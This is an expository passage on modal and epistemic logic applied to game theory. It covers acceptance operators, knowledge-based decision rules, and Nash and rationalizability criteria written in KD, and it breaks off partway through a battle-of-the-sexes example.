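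Each acceptance operator has two indices, a set of agents J and a social context x, such as a court, a team or a religion. Acc_J:x(A) means that if the agents in J function together as members of x, they accept A. Let g be "the client is guilty" and let ⊥ be any contradiction. Three formulas describe the lawyer, who is agent 1:

- B_1(g): she believes that he is guilty.
- Acc_1:court(¬g): in court, she accepts that he is not.
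- ¬Acc_1:court(⊥): she is functioning as a lawyer in court.

The last formula has this reading because, by convention, accepting a contradiction in a context means not functioning as a member of that context. The table compares the axioms with those of KD.

| Principle | KD | Logic of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| K | yes | yes |
| Necessitation | yes | yes |
| D | yes | only while the agents function as members |
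| 4 and 5 | no | yes, including from one context to another |
| T | no | no |
| Unanimity | no counterpart | the members accept that if each of them accepts A, then A |
| Inclusion | no counterpart | if a functioning group accepts A, so does every part of it |

If D were an axiom here, every agent would always function as a member of every group. In the umbrella example, an agent who considers no worlds possible believes everything and cannot decide. In the logic of acceptance, an empty set of worlds for the court only means that the lawyer is not at work. While she is at work, she cannot accept both g and ¬g, because by K she would then accept ⊥.

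The introspection axioms apply across contexts. In Herzig and Lorini's example, a group of people accept the President as the supreme authority when they function as French citizens, and the Pope when they function as Catholics. As Catholics, they accept that they accept the President's authority as French citizens. The two acceptances do not conflict, because they are indexed to different contexts.

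Acc_J:x(Acc_J:x(A) → A) is a theorem, so within one context, agents accept that whatever they accept is true. Its counterpart for belief, B(B(A) → A), is a theorem of KD45. But the mixed formula B_1(Acc_1:court(¬g) → ¬g) should not be a theorem. If it were, the lawyer would have to believe by K that her client is innocent, because she is aware of what she accepts in court. She believes that he is guilty, and D rules out believing both.

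Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues, in *On Modal Logics of Group Belief*, add the further axiom that if a set of agents functions as members of a context, so does every subset of it. Herzig and Lorini reject this axiom because eleven players can make up a football team when ten of them do not. The disagreement is about what "functioning" means. Gaudou and colleagues take it to mean only that each agent sees himself and the others as members, which is as true of ten of the players as of all eleven.

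The unanimity axiom is a cautious way to derive a group's acceptances from those of its members. Majority voting is less cautious, and Herzig and Lorini show that it can lead to a contradiction. Three judges must decide whether to admit a student to a PhD programme. They all accept that he qualifies if and only if he is good at both mathematics and English. The first judge accepts that he is good at both, the second that he is good only at mathematics, and the third that he is good only at English. By majority, the committee accepts that he is good at mathematics and that he is good at English, so by K it accepts that he qualifies. But the second and third judges accept that he does not qualify, so by majority the committee accepts that too. The lottery paradox has the same structure, with a probability of 1/3 in place of each judge's vote.

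### Acting only on what one knows

A stricter rule is to use only what one knows as a premise. Goldschmidt calls such principles Knowledge-Reasons norms in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Decision Theories*. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, for example, hold that it is appropriate to treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. Such a rule fits KD well because knowledge satisfies T, which implies D, and an idealised agent knows whatever follows from what she knows. The lottery is not a problem for this rule if, as many philosophers think, nobody knows before the draw that a particular ticket will lose.

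Knowledge-based decision theories turn this idea into rules for choosing. Hawthorne and Stanley tentatively propose that an agent should maximise her expected utility and give everything she knows a probability of 1. Goldschmidt adds a rule for learning, under which the agent's probability for any event is its original probability conditional on E, the set of states compatible with what she knows. Her utilities do not change with her knowledge.

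Goldschmidt proves that this theory is equivalent to seven axioms about how her preferences depend on the set E, except when E's original probability is zero. The axioms do not refer to probability or utility, so one can judge the theory by asking whether each axiom describes good practical reasoning, though two of them raise special problems.

One axiom is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats were going to win the next election, and also if he knew the Republicans were. He concludes that he should buy it even though he does not know who will win. The axiom generalizes this inference, but it fails when knowledge affects the outcome. In an example by Aumann, Hart and Perry, someone would enjoy a book if she knew A wrote it, and also if she knew B wrote it, because she could then connect it with the author's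 other works. If she does not know which of them wrote it, she may reasonably prefer not to read it. Goldschmidt suggests that the theory may have to leave out such cases.

The other axiom, reliance, requires her to be indifferent between two acts if they have the same outcome in every state compatible with what she knows. Suppose she knows that it is Wednesday, and has to choose between these acts:

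| | It is Wednesday | It is not Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| **f** | ice cream | death tomorrow morning |
| **g** | ice cream | ice cream |

Reliance implies that she should be indifferent between f and g. If f also paid a dollar on Wednesday, reliance and the sure-thing axiom would require her to choose f. But people sometimes wrongly think they know what day it is, so risking one's life for a dollar on that basis seems reckless.

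Philosophers have answered this objection in several ways. Some say that she stops knowing that it is Wednesday once she considers f, because the stakes are high. Timothy Williamson accepts the theory's verdict but adds that an agent with good cognitive habits would choose g. Moritz Schulz proposes that when more is at stake, she should rely only on what she knows that she knows, or on knowledge of a still higher order. His proposal explains her caution while allowing that she still knows what day it is, but it gives up the rule that knowing something is enough to rely on it.

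Under the knowledge rule, an analyst can also criticise player 1 in the earlier example, where she wrongly expected L. She did not know that player 2 would choose L, so she should not have relied on it, although she could not have told that her belief was false.

The objection about Wednesday also applies to decisions in KD, because a player who believes L treats it as settled. Suppose U in the standard example gives player 1 a payoff of −100 instead of 0 if player 2 chooses R. If she believes that he will choose L, she still concludes that she should choose U. But if she holds that belief with a probability of 0.95, U has an expected payoff of −3.1 and D has one of 1.1. Under Bratman's distinction, she can avoid this result by continuing to believe that player 2 will choose L but not accepting it as a premise in a game where a mistake would lower her payoff so much. An analyst who uses KD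 to derive her decision would then have to leave that belief out of the premises.

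## Criteria of prediction and decision written in the logic

A player's beliefs lead to a decision only if she also has a rule for choosing. Suzuki and Kaneko call this rule a prediction-decision criterion because it covers both what she expects the other player to do and how she responds. In KD, a criterion is a set of formulas that the player believes, just as she believes formulas about the payoffs.

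### Decisions and predictions as formulas

The criteria use the atomic formulas from the background section, Pr_i(s; t) for preferences and I_i(s_i) for good decisions. In the standard example, player 1 chooses U or D and player 2 chooses L or R. We write best_1(U; L) for the formula expressing "U is a best response to L", and dom_2(L) for the formula expressing "L is strictly dominant for player 2", which is ¬Pr_2((U,R); (U,L)) ∧ ¬Pr_2((D,R); (D,L)).

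The logic needs no separate symbol for predictions. Within player 1's beliefs, I_1(U) concerns her own decision, and B_2(I_2(L)) is her prediction of player 2's decision. The prediction includes B_2 because player 2 acts on his own view of what is good for him. For example, player 1 may believe that L is better for player 2 but that he has misread the payoffs and prefers R. Then B_1(I_2(L)) expresses her opinion about his interests, while B_1(B_2(I_2(R))) expresses her prediction.

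A prediction in this sense is about which strategies player 2 regards as good decisions, and there may be several. If so, player 1 has several predictions and needs a criterion for what to do with them.

### Criteria that need little depth

The simplest criteria involve no prediction at all. By the dominant-strategy criterion, a strategy is good if and only if it is strictly dominant:

I_2(s_2) ↔ dom_2(s_2), for each strategy s_2.

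A criterion needs both directions to lead to both positive and negative decisions. Player 2 uses dom_2(L) → I_2(L) to derive that L is good, and I_2(R) → dom_2(R) to derive that R is not.

Hu and Kaneko (2012), in *Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability*, discuss another criterion that uses no predictions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's maximin criterion. Under this criterion, a player chooses the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, so she needs to know only her own payoffs. In the standard example, U guarantees player 1 a payoff of 0 and D guarantees her 1, so she chooses D. Player 2 chooses L, which guarantees him 2, and player 1 gets 1. She would have got 2 if she had predicted L and chosen U.

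To make that prediction, she needs a criterion of depth 2, which is to choose a best response to a player who chooses his dominant strategy. The table shows the derivation of U from this criterion. Lines 1, 2, 7 and 8 are assumptions about what player 1 believes.

| Line | Formula | Reason | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B_1(B_2(dom_2(L))) | assumption: player 2's payoffs | 2 |
| 2 | B_1(B_2(dom_2(L) → I_2(L))) | assumption: player 2's criterion | 2 |
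| 3 | B_2(dom_2(L) → I_2(L)) → (B_2(dom_2(L)) → B_2(I_2(L))) | axiom K for player 2 | 1 |
| 4 | B_1(line 3) | necessitation | 2 |
| 5 | B_1(B_2(dom_2(L)) → B_2(I_2(L))) | lines 2 and 4, K for player 1 | 2 |
| 6 | B_1(B_2(I_2(L))) | lines 1 and 5, K for player 1 | 2 |
| 7 | B_1(best_1(U; L)) | assumption: player 1's payoffs | 1 |
| 8 | B_1(B_2(I_2(L)) → (best_1(U; L) → I_1(U))) | assumption: player 1's criterion | 2 |
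| 9 | B_1(best_1(U; L) → I_1(U)) | lines 6 and 8, K for player 1 | 1 |
| 10 | B_1(I_1(U)) | lines 7 and 9, K for player 1 | 1 |

The derivation uses K once for player 2 and four times for player 1. No formula is deeper than 2, so the derivation fits in KD_2. A player in Kaneko and Nagashima's GLp cannot take the step in line 4, because it requires player 1 to believe that player 2 can reason. Line 8 can refer to a single prediction because player 2 has only one strictly dominant strategy.

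Lines 1 to 6 repeat player 2's reasoning inside player 1's beliefs. Player 2 derives B_2(I_2(L)) from B_2(dom_2(L)) and his criterion by applying K once. Suzuki and Kaneko call this kind of match between decision-making and prediction-making an inner parallelism.

### The Nash criterion

Player 1 could stop at depth 2 because player 2 did not need to predict her choice. If both players need predictions, each criterion has to refer to the other. Under the criteria in Hu and Kaneko's 2026 paper, player 1 chooses a strategy that is best against all her predictions of player 2's possible decisions, and player 2 does the same with his predictions of hers. Each player must derive these predictions from the other's criterion, which leads to an infinite regress of beliefs.

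Hu writes the criterion as three conditions, based on joint work with Kaneko. For player 1, they hold for all strategies s_1 and s_2:

- **N0:** I_1(s_1) → (B_2(I_2(s_2)) → best_1(s_1; s_2)). A good decision is a best response to every predicted decision.
- **N1:** I_1(s_1) → B_2(B_1(I_1(s_1))). If a strategy is a good decision for player 1, player 2 predicts it correctly.
- **N2:** I_1(s_1) → (B_2(I_2(s_2)) for at least one s_2). If player 1 has a good decision, she has a prediction.

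Player 2's conditions are the same with the roles exchanged.

N2 is needed because N0 is a condition on every prediction, so it holds trivially if there are none. In matching pennies, let player 1 win if the coins match. Consider a model with a single world that both players consider possible, where heads and tails are both good decisions for player 1 and neither is a good decision for player 2. N0 holds for player 1 because there is no s_2 for which B_2(I_2(s_2)) is true. N1 holds for her because player 2 believes that player 1 believes both of player 1's strategies to be good. Player 2 meets all three conditions because each begins with "if s_2 is a good decision", and neither of her strategies is. So without N2, player 1 could regard both heads and tails as best against everything she predicts, because she predicts nothing.

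With N2, the conditions lead to Nash equilibrium. The following steps take place within player 1's beliefs. She also believes that player 2 believes his version of N0. Suppose s_1 is a good decision for her.

1. By N2, there is some s_2 that player 2 believes to be a good decision for himself.
2. By N0, s_1 is a best response to s_2.
3. By N1, player 2 believes that she believes s_1 to be good.
4. By K and his own version of N0, player 2 believes that s_2 is a best response to s_1.

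So a strategy can be good for player 1 only if it belongs to a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, given the payoffs she believes in and those she believes player 2 believes in.

In the standard example, this argument excludes D. D is not a best response to L, so by step 2 player 1 would have to predict R. By step 4, player 2 would then have to believe that R is a best response to D. But player 1 believes that he believes the opposite, since R gives him 0 against D and L gives him 2. By axiom D, he cannot believe both, and by necessitation she believes that his beliefs obey this axiom. She therefore concludes that D is not a good decision. The deepest formula in the argument is B_1(B_2(B_1(I_1(D)))), which has depth 3.

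All three conditions say what must be true if a strategy is good, so they would also hold if no strategy were good. Hu therefore adds an axiom, WF, to allow a positive decision on U. WF says that if a property of strategies meets the three conditions and is stated only in terms of preferences and beliefs, then every strategy with that property is a good decision. Being a good decision is then the weakest property that meets the conditions. In the standard example, U is player 1's only strategy that belongs to an equilibrium, and with WF she can derive that it is good.

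Hu and Kaneko's informal versions do the same with sets. Let E_1 be the set of player 1's possible decisions and E_2 the set of player 2's. If both are non-empty, they meet the criterion exactly when every pair of strategies, one from each set, is a Nash equilibrium. Many such pairs of sets can exist. Hu and Kaneko take the greatest pair, because the players have no information beyond the game and the criterion that would justify leaving a strategy out. If there is no greatest pair, the game is unsolvable.

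In the 2026 paper, Hu and Kaneko trace these ideas to postulates that the economist Leif Johansen proposed in 1982 for games with one equilibrium. Johansen assumed that a player maximises her payoff against her prediction, that the other player is rational in the same way, and that he can correctly predict any rational decision. The last assumption corresponds to N1. Johansen called both players and decisions "rational" without defining the term. Hu and Kaneko replace it with a player's logical ability and basic beliefs.

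### Every prediction or some prediction

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed a more permissive theory in 1984, called rationalizability. In Hu and Kaneko's version, a player chooses a strategy that is best against *some* of her predictions, where the Nash criterion has *all*. The corresponding formula is:

I_1(s_1) → (B_2(I_2(s_2)) ∧ best_1(s_1; s_2) for at least one s_2).

This condition already requires a prediction, so it cannot hold vacuously and therefore replaces both N0 and N2. Hu and colleagues analyse rationalizability in one of their infinitary extensions of KD.

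A simple procedure also finds the rationalizable strategies. It starts with all strategies, keeps those that are a best response to at least one remaining strategy of the other player, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In a finite game, some strategies always remain, including every strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two criteria agree. These are the payoffs that Hu and Kaneko use:

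| | Silent | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Confess** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

Confessing gives a player 6 rather than 5 if the other stays silent, and 3 rather than 1 if the other confesses. Staying silent is therefore never a best response, and both criteria allow only confessing. Since confessing is strictly dominant, the players would reach the same decision at depth 1 without any prediction.

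In matching pennies, the criteria disagree completely:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Under the Nash criterion, player 1 rejects both of her strategies. If heads were good, she would have to predict that player 2 chooses heads, and he would have to regard heads as a best response to heads, which it is not. The same argument rules out tails. Under the rationalizability criterion, she accepts both. Heads is her best response if player 2 chooses heads. He would choose heads if he expected tails from her, she would choose tails if she expected tails from him, and he would choose tails if he expected heads from her. This returns to her choice of heads, so the cycle supports all four strategies.

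The Nash criterion gives her no strategy to play because randomised choices are left out. If the players may toss coins, matching pennies has an equilibrium in which each chooses heads with probability 1/2. Hu and Kaneko think that their argument can accommodate such strategies if a player really uses a random device and the probabilities are numbers, such as rationals, that are simple enough for someone with finite logical abilities.

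Adding one option to matching pennies reverses the advantage:

| | M | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 5, 5 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **Heads** | −2, −2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −2, −2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

(M, M) is the only Nash equilibrium here, so under the Nash criterion both players should choose M. The rationalizability criterion still allows every action, because heads and tails support one another as before. It therefore gives the players no guidance, although (M, M) is by far the best outcome for both.

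### The other player's independence

Hu and Kaneko's main argument for "every" concerns the other player's freedom to choose. Consider a game in which player 2 always gets the same payoff:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

Suppose player 2 uses the maximin criterion and therefore regards both L and R as good, and player 1 predicts this. Hu and Kaneko's 2012 paper describes mixed criteria of this kind, in which one player uses maximin and the other responds to it. D is a best response to both L and R, while U is a best response only to L. If player 1 has to consider every prediction, she chooses D. If one prediction is enough, she may also choose U on the assumption that player 2 will choose L. But player 2 makes that choice, and nothing in his payoffs or his criterion favours L over R.

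Hu and Kaneko hold that a player who respects the other as an independent decision-maker cannot select one of his possible decisions on his behalf. They object that rationalizability lets her do this "without any reasoning", and that she also assumes, at every level of belief, that the other player does it. In slides from 2013, they called rationalizability "an incorrect concept" relative to the independence of the other's mind. The 2026 paper more mildly calls the quantifier "for some" highly speculative.

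They also compare a player with an outside theorist. Under both criteria, the theorist counts every strategy that meets the condition as a possible decision. Under the Nash criterion, player 1 treats player 2's possible decisions in the same way, but under the rationalizability criterion she needs only one of them. If the theorist also needed only one, the criterion would require only that some strategy of player 1 be a best response to some strategy of player 2, which is true in any finite game. This comparison is less convincing than the example, because the theorist can list every strategy without choosing one, whereas player 1 has to act.

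In 2012, Hu and Kaneko linked the two criteria to free will and determinism. The usual justification of rationalizability starts from a complete description of the players' actions and mental states. Hu and Kaneko considered this approach more natural under determinism. The Nash criterion instead describes predictions that a player actively infers. But one can describe a player's beliefs completely without claiming that anything determined them. The possible-worlds models of KD also describe what each player believes at each world, and Hu uses them to prove results about the Nash criterion.

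A theorem from the 1980s, cited by Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2017) in *Reasoning about rationality*, provides a strong defence of rationalizability: a strategy is rationalizable if and only if there is a model in which a player chooses it and everyone's rationality is common belief. The player in such a model has a definite belief about the other player and chooses a best response to it, rather than picking a prediction at random. Saying that she responds to "some" belief means only that the analyst does not know which one she has. In matching pennies, a player who is certain of heads and a player who is certain of tails can both be rational, and each can believe that the other player is rational too. The analyst would need a further assumption about where their beliefs come from to rule out either of them.

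An analyst can use rationalizability to find which choices are compatible with common belief in rationality, and the Nash criterion to find what a player can work out from the payoffs and the criterion alone. For the second purpose, Hu and Kaneko have the better argument, because in their example U depends on the premise that player 2 will choose L rather than R, which player 1 cannot derive. If player 1 has some other reason to believe it, the analyst can add it to her assumptions.

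### Common knowledge of Nash equilibrium

Kaneko and Nagashima had already axiomatised good decisions in 1996, in their logic GLω. They call them "final decisions" and allow any number of players and randomised strategies. For two players, their axioms correspond closely to Hu's conditions:

| Kaneko and Nagashima's axioms | Hu's conditions |
|---|---|
| A final decision is a strategy, possibly a randomised one. | The notation I_i(s_i) already ensures this. |
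| It maximises the player's payoff, given the other's final decision. | N0: it is best against every predicted decision. |
| If one player has a final decision, so does the other. | N2: a player with a good decision has a prediction. |
| Both players know that it is a final decision. | N1: the other player predicts it. |

The main difference, in the second row, is that Kaneko and Nagashima refer to the other player's actual final decision, as an outside investigator would, whereas N0 refers to what player 1 predicts. Hu's player 1 can therefore apply the criterion even if she is completely wrong about player 2.

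If both players know that U is a final decision, they also need to know what a final decision is, so they must know the axioms. For the same reason, each must know that the other knows them, and so on. Kaneko and Nagashima therefore assume that the axioms are common knowledge. They then prove that if s_1 and s_2 are final decisions, it is common knowledge that (s_1, s_2) is a Nash equilibrium:

1. Each strategy maximises its player's payoff given the other, so (s_1, s_2) is a Nash equilibrium.
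2. The axioms are common knowledge, so the players can repeat step 1 at any depth. For example, if player 1 believes that player 2 believes that s_1 and s_2 are final decisions, she also believes that he believes the pair to be an equilibrium.
3. By repeated use of the last axiom in the table, each player believes that s_1 and s_2 are final decisions, believes that the other believes it, and so on.
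4. From steps 2 and 3, each player believes that the pair is an equilibrium, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

This conclusion is stronger than Nash equilibrium, which depends only on the payoffs. In the standard example, (U, L) is an equilibrium whatever the players believe. If player 1 mistakenly believes that player 2's payoffs are reversed, she believes that (U, L) is not an equilibrium, so the players lack common knowledge that it is one. In that case, U and L cannot both be final decisions.

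Kaneko and Nagashima also prove a converse, assuming that the solvability of the game is common knowledge and that being a final decision is the weakest property that meets the axioms, as in WF. In the two-player case, s_1 is then a final decision for player 1 if and only if there is some s_2 for which it is common knowledge that (s_1, s_2) is an equilibrium. The players must have common knowledge that a particular pair is an equilibrium, not just that an equilibrium exists.

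Players can reach an equilibrium under much weaker assumptions. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) proves, separately for optimistic and pessimistic players, that if all players are rational and right about the others' choices, their choices form an equilibrium in a suitably adapted sense. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger had proved a similar result for standard games. Suppose player 1 in the standard example expects L because of a dream and responds with U, while player 2 expects U because of a horoscope and responds with L. They are in equilibrium, although neither has thought about the other's reasons.

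These results do not contradict Kaneko and Nagashima's theorem. Correct beliefs are enough to explain why the players' choices fit together, but they do not explain how the players came to have those beliefs. Kaneko and Nagashima start from the axioms and ask what a final decision must be. Their conclusion is stronger mainly because they assume as an axiom that both players know every final decision, which rules out cases where one player reaches a good decision that the other fails to anticipate.

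### The decision rule as a parameter

All the criteria for choosing against a prediction so far look at one predicted strategy at a time. This can exclude a sensible compromise. Here are player 1's payoffs in another game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 3 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 |

If she predicts both L and R, no strategy is best against every prediction, and only a and b are best against some prediction. But if she considers L and R equally likely, c gives her 2 and each of the others gives her 1.5 on average. The original theory of rationalizability allows c, because it lets players assign probabilities to each other's strategies. The maximin criterion also selects c.

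Bjorndahl and colleagues define a decision rule as a function that takes a player's probabilities for what the others will do and returns a non-empty set of strategies, so no one rule is built into their logic. One rule returns the strategies with the highest expected utility, and another returns those with the best worst case among the outcomes the player considers possible. A player is rational, relative to a rule, if she plays a strategy from the set the rule returns.

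Their language has a formula play_i(s_i), "player i is playing s_i", and a formula RAT_i, "player i is rational". B_i(A) means that player i gives A a probability of 1. They add six groups of axioms to KD45:

- Each player plays at least one strategy.
- No player plays more than one.
- Each player is certain of the strategy she is playing.
- Each player is certain whether she is rational.
- If a player is rational and plays s_i, then some probabilities over exactly the strategies she considers possible for the others would make s_i a best response under her rule.
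- If she plays s_i and is not rational, then some such probabilities would make s_i fail to be a best response.

Only the last two groups depend on the payoffs and the decision rule. For player 1 in the standard example, the two rules give these results:

| What player 1 considers possible | Best by expected utility | Best by worst case |
|---|---|---|
| L only | U | U |
| R only | D | D |
| both L and R | U or D, depending on the probabilities | D |

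Under expected utility, player 1 being rational and playing U implies that she considers L possible. Under the worst-case rule, it implies that she is certain of L.

Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that the axioms are sound and complete for every finite game and every choice of decision rules. This is surprising for expected utility, since the only probabilities the axioms involve are 0 and 1. In the standard example, U maximises player 1's expected utility only if she gives L a probability of at least 3/4. The axioms are complete without this condition because the language cannot express it. If the language had an operator for each probability, the system would no longer be complete. In a language that can compare sums of probabilities, one can define rationality as maximising expected utility, but Bjorndahl and colleagues point out that its axioms would then describe probability and explain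 little about rationality.

The system also leads to U in the standard example, with a shorter derivation. R is never a best response for player 2, so he plays L if he is rational. If player 1 believes that he is rational, she is certain that he plays L, and if she is rational herself, she plays U. This argument assumes only the belief B_1(RAT_2), which has depth 1. The derivation in KD needed depth 2 because it explicitly included what player 2 believes about his payoffs and his criterion.

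The last two groups of axioms build the consequences of the payoffs into the logic, so player 1 cannot believe both that player 2 is rational and that player 2 plays R. This shorter route therefore cannot describe a player 1 who reverses player 2's payoffs, whereas Hu's approach can. The formulas also have different purposes. RAT_1 is a test of the strategy that player 1 is playing, of which she is already certain, while I_1(U) is a conclusion she can reach before she has chosen.

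Players in Bjorndahl and colleagues' system can, however, be uncertain about each other's decision rules, and RAT_i is not enough to express this. In one example, two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Player 1 gets 3 if both choose Bach, 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 if they choose differently. If she considers the other player equally likely to choose either, Bach gives her 1.5 on average and Stravinsky gives her 1. The worst-case payoff is 0 for either concert. Choosing Bach is therefore rational whether she maximizes her average payoff or her worst-case payoff, and her choice does not show which rule she used. Bjorndahl and colleagues add formulas that state which rule a player is actually following, and they require her strategy to be one that this rule allows.

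They use these formulas to extend rationalizability to other decision rules, partly because of the traveller's dilemma. In this game, two people each claim a sum of money and both receive about the lower amount, with a small bonus for whoever claimed less. Common belief in expected utility maximisation leads to very low claims, but people in experiments usually claim much more. If players can follow other rules, a player who sees an unexpectedly high claim can suppose that the other person was trying to avoid regret, rather than conclude that he is irrational.

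## The infinite regress of beliefs and games without a derivable decision

Under the Nash criterion, player 1 cannot choose until she has predicted player 2's decision, and he chooses by a rule that refers to his prediction of hers. In her condition N0, the prediction appears as B_2(I_2(s_2)). Since I_2(s_2) is only an atomic proposition, she can derive nothing about it without beliefs about player 2's payoffs and criterion. His criterion contains B_1(I_1(s_1)), so he needs beliefs about her payoffs and criterion, and she has to attribute these beliefs to him. Write g_i for the formulas that describe player i's preferences, and N_i for player i's conditions N0, N1 and N2 together. Player 1 then needs this series of beliefs:

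B_1(g_1 ∧ N_1), B_1(B_2(g_2 ∧ N_2)), B_1(B_2(B_1(g_1 ∧ N_1))), …

The series has no last member, because each criterion in it refers to a prediction that depends on the next one.

Player 1 cannot derive the deeper beliefs from the shallower ones. Kaneko and Nagashima encountered the same regress in 1996 and pointed out that, in ordinary finite formulas, each level needs a new assumption. This is because, if C is a consistent formula of depth less than k and KD does not prove D, then KD does not prove that C implies a belief in D nested k levels deep. Whether C is true at a world depends only on worlds fewer than k steps away, so one can make D false at a world k steps away without affecting C. In 2024, Hu and Kaneko used this result to show that no formula of KD is equivalent to a whole regress, so the logic needs a new operator to express one.

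### The regress operator

Hu adds an operator Ir_i to the two-player version of KD. Ir_1(A_1; A_2) means that player 1 believes A_1, believes that player 2 believes A_2, believes that player 2 believes that she believes A_1, and so on. One axiom and one rule govern the operator:

- **Axiom:** Ir_i(A_i; A_j) → B_i(A_i) ∧ B_i(B_j(A_j)) ∧ B_i(B_j(Ir_i(A_i; A_j))).
- **Rule:** from D → B_i(A_i) ∧ B_i(B_j(A_j)) ∧ B_i(B_j(D)), infer D → Ir_i(A_i; A_j).

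The axiom yields every belief in the series. For example, B_1(B_2(B_1(A_1))) follows in four steps, with Ir_1 short for Ir_1(A_1; A_2):

1. Ir_1 → B_1(A_1). This is part of the axiom.
2. B_1(B_2(Ir_1 → B_1(A_1))). This follows from line 1 by using necessitation twice.
3. B_1(B_2(Ir_1)) → B_1(B_2(B_1(A_1))). This follows from line 2 by K.
4. Ir_1 → B_1(B_2(B_1(A_1))). This follows from line 3 and the last part of the axiom.

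Conversely, by the rule, if a formula D implies the first two beliefs and that player 1 believes that player 2 believes D, then D implies the whole regress. Suppose D is the conjunction of Ir_1(A_1; A_2) and Ir_1(A_1 → C_1; A_2 → C_2). D implies B_1(C_1) and B_1(B_2(C_2)) by K, and it implies B_1(B_2(D)) by the axiom. By the rule, D then implies Ir_1(C_1; C_2), so player 1 can draw a conclusion at every level at once.

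In a model, Ir_1(A_1; A_2) is true at w exactly when every path from w that alternates between the players' accessibility relations, starting with player 1's, has A_1 true after each of player 1's steps and A_2 true after each of player 2's. Under this definition, the axiom is true in every serial model. The rule is also sound, because a D that meets the rule's condition is true again after every two steps.

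Common knowledge of A includes A itself and the beliefs of both players, whereas the regress Ir_1 describes only player 1's beliefs, none of which has to be true. In *Konnyaku Mondo*, for example, the monk has a regress of beliefs in which the gestures were a debate, while Rokubei has one in which they were a quarrel. Ir_1(A_1; A_2) does not imply that player 1 believes A_2, since she may think that player 2 is wrong about his own payoffs.

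Adding the truth axiom T removes these differences. In slides from 2013, Hu and Kaneko state that Ir_i(A_i; A_j) is then equivalent to common knowledge of A_1 ∧ A_2. For example, by T, B_1(B_2(A_2)) implies B_2(A_2), which implies A_2.

### Solvable games

For the Nash criterion, Hu assumes three regresses: Ir_1(g_1; g_2) for the payoffs, Ir_1(N_1; N_2) for the conditions, and Ir_1(WF_1; WF_2) for the axiom WF, which makes positive decisions possible. Let Δ_1 be the set of these assumptions. Player 1's decision on s_1 is positive if B_1(I_1(s_1)) is derivable from Δ_1 and negative if B_1(¬I_1(s_1)) is derivable from it. If neither is derivable, she has no decision on s_1.

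The result depends on whether the game's equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if (s_1, s_2) and (t_1, t_2) are equilibria, so is (s_1, t_2). Equivalently, there is a set E_1 of strategies for player 1 and a set E_2 for player 2 such that the equilibria are exactly the pairs with one strategy from each. John Nash, who introduced this property in 1951, called a game solvable if it has at least one equilibrium and its equilibria are interchangeable.

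Hu and Kaneko's theorem covers both kinds of game:

- In a solvable game, each player has a positive decision on every strategy that belongs to an equilibrium and a negative decision on every other strategy.
- In an unsolvable game with at least one equilibrium, each player still has a negative decision on every strategy that belongs to none. But each has at least one equilibrium strategy on which neither decision is derivable.

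Matching pennies is unsolvable because it has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but the players do reach a decision on every strategy, which is to reject it.

A game with several equilibria can be solvable. Hu and Kaneko's slides include a game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other chooses:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player is indifferent between a and b whatever the other does, so all four pairs are equilibria and both strategies are good. The players may still choose (b, b) and get nothing. A positive decision on a strategy means that the player cannot do better against her predictions, but it does not guarantee her a good outcome.

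Hu's example of a solvable game has three strategies for each player:

| | R1 | R2 | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **D2** | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | 0, 1 |
| **U** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 5, 5 |

The only equilibrium is (U, L). Player 1 rejects D1 by the same argument that excluded D in the standard example. D1 is a best response only to R1, so she would have to predict R1. Player 2 would then have to believe that R1 is a best response to D1. But she believes that he knows his own payoffs, and R1 gives him −2 against D1 while R2 gives him 2.

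She rejects D2 in the same way, because it is a best response only to R2, and player 2 does better with R1 against D2. Under the rationalizability criterion, she would keep both strategies, since D1, R1, D2 and R2 form a cycle in which each is a best response to the next.

The positive decision on U requires WF. WF is consistent if it applies only to properties that all good decisions already have. If such a property meets N0 to N2, every strategy with that property is good. Without this restriction, WF would make a strategy good whenever it had some property that met N0 to N2. In a game with two separate equilibria, belonging to one and belonging to the other could each meet these conditions. The strategies from both would then be good, which would violate N0.

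The argument against D1 and D2 shows that every good decision in Hu's game belongs to an equilibrium. Belonging to an equilibrium also meets the three conditions, so U is good by WF. The proof for other solvable games is similar and uses interchangeability to establish N0. If s_1 belongs to one equilibrium and s_2 to another, N0 requires s_1 to be a best response to s_2, which is guaranteed if (s_1, s_2) is also an equilibrium.

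### The battle of the sexes

Two people want to spend the day together, but player 1 prefers a board game and player 2 prefers hiking:

| | Board game | Hiking |
|---|---|---|
| **Board game** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Hiking** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one for each activity. They are not interchangeable, because if player 1 follows one and player 2 the other, they spend the day apart and get nothing. Kaneko gives this game as an example in which the criterion neither recommends nor rules out either strategy.

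Two models prove this. Each has a single world, which both players consider possible, with the payoffs from the table. In the first model, the board game is a good decision for both players and hiking is good for neither. In the second, the reverse is true.

With only one world, B_i(A) is true exactly when A is true, and Ir_1(A_1; A_2) is true exactly when A_1 and A_2 are. So we only need to check the payoffs, the conditions and WF at that world. In the board-game model:

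- The payoffs hold by construction.
- N0 holds because the board game is each player's best response to the board game.
- N1 holds because each player believes whatever is true.
- N2 holds because each player who has a good decision predicts one for the other.
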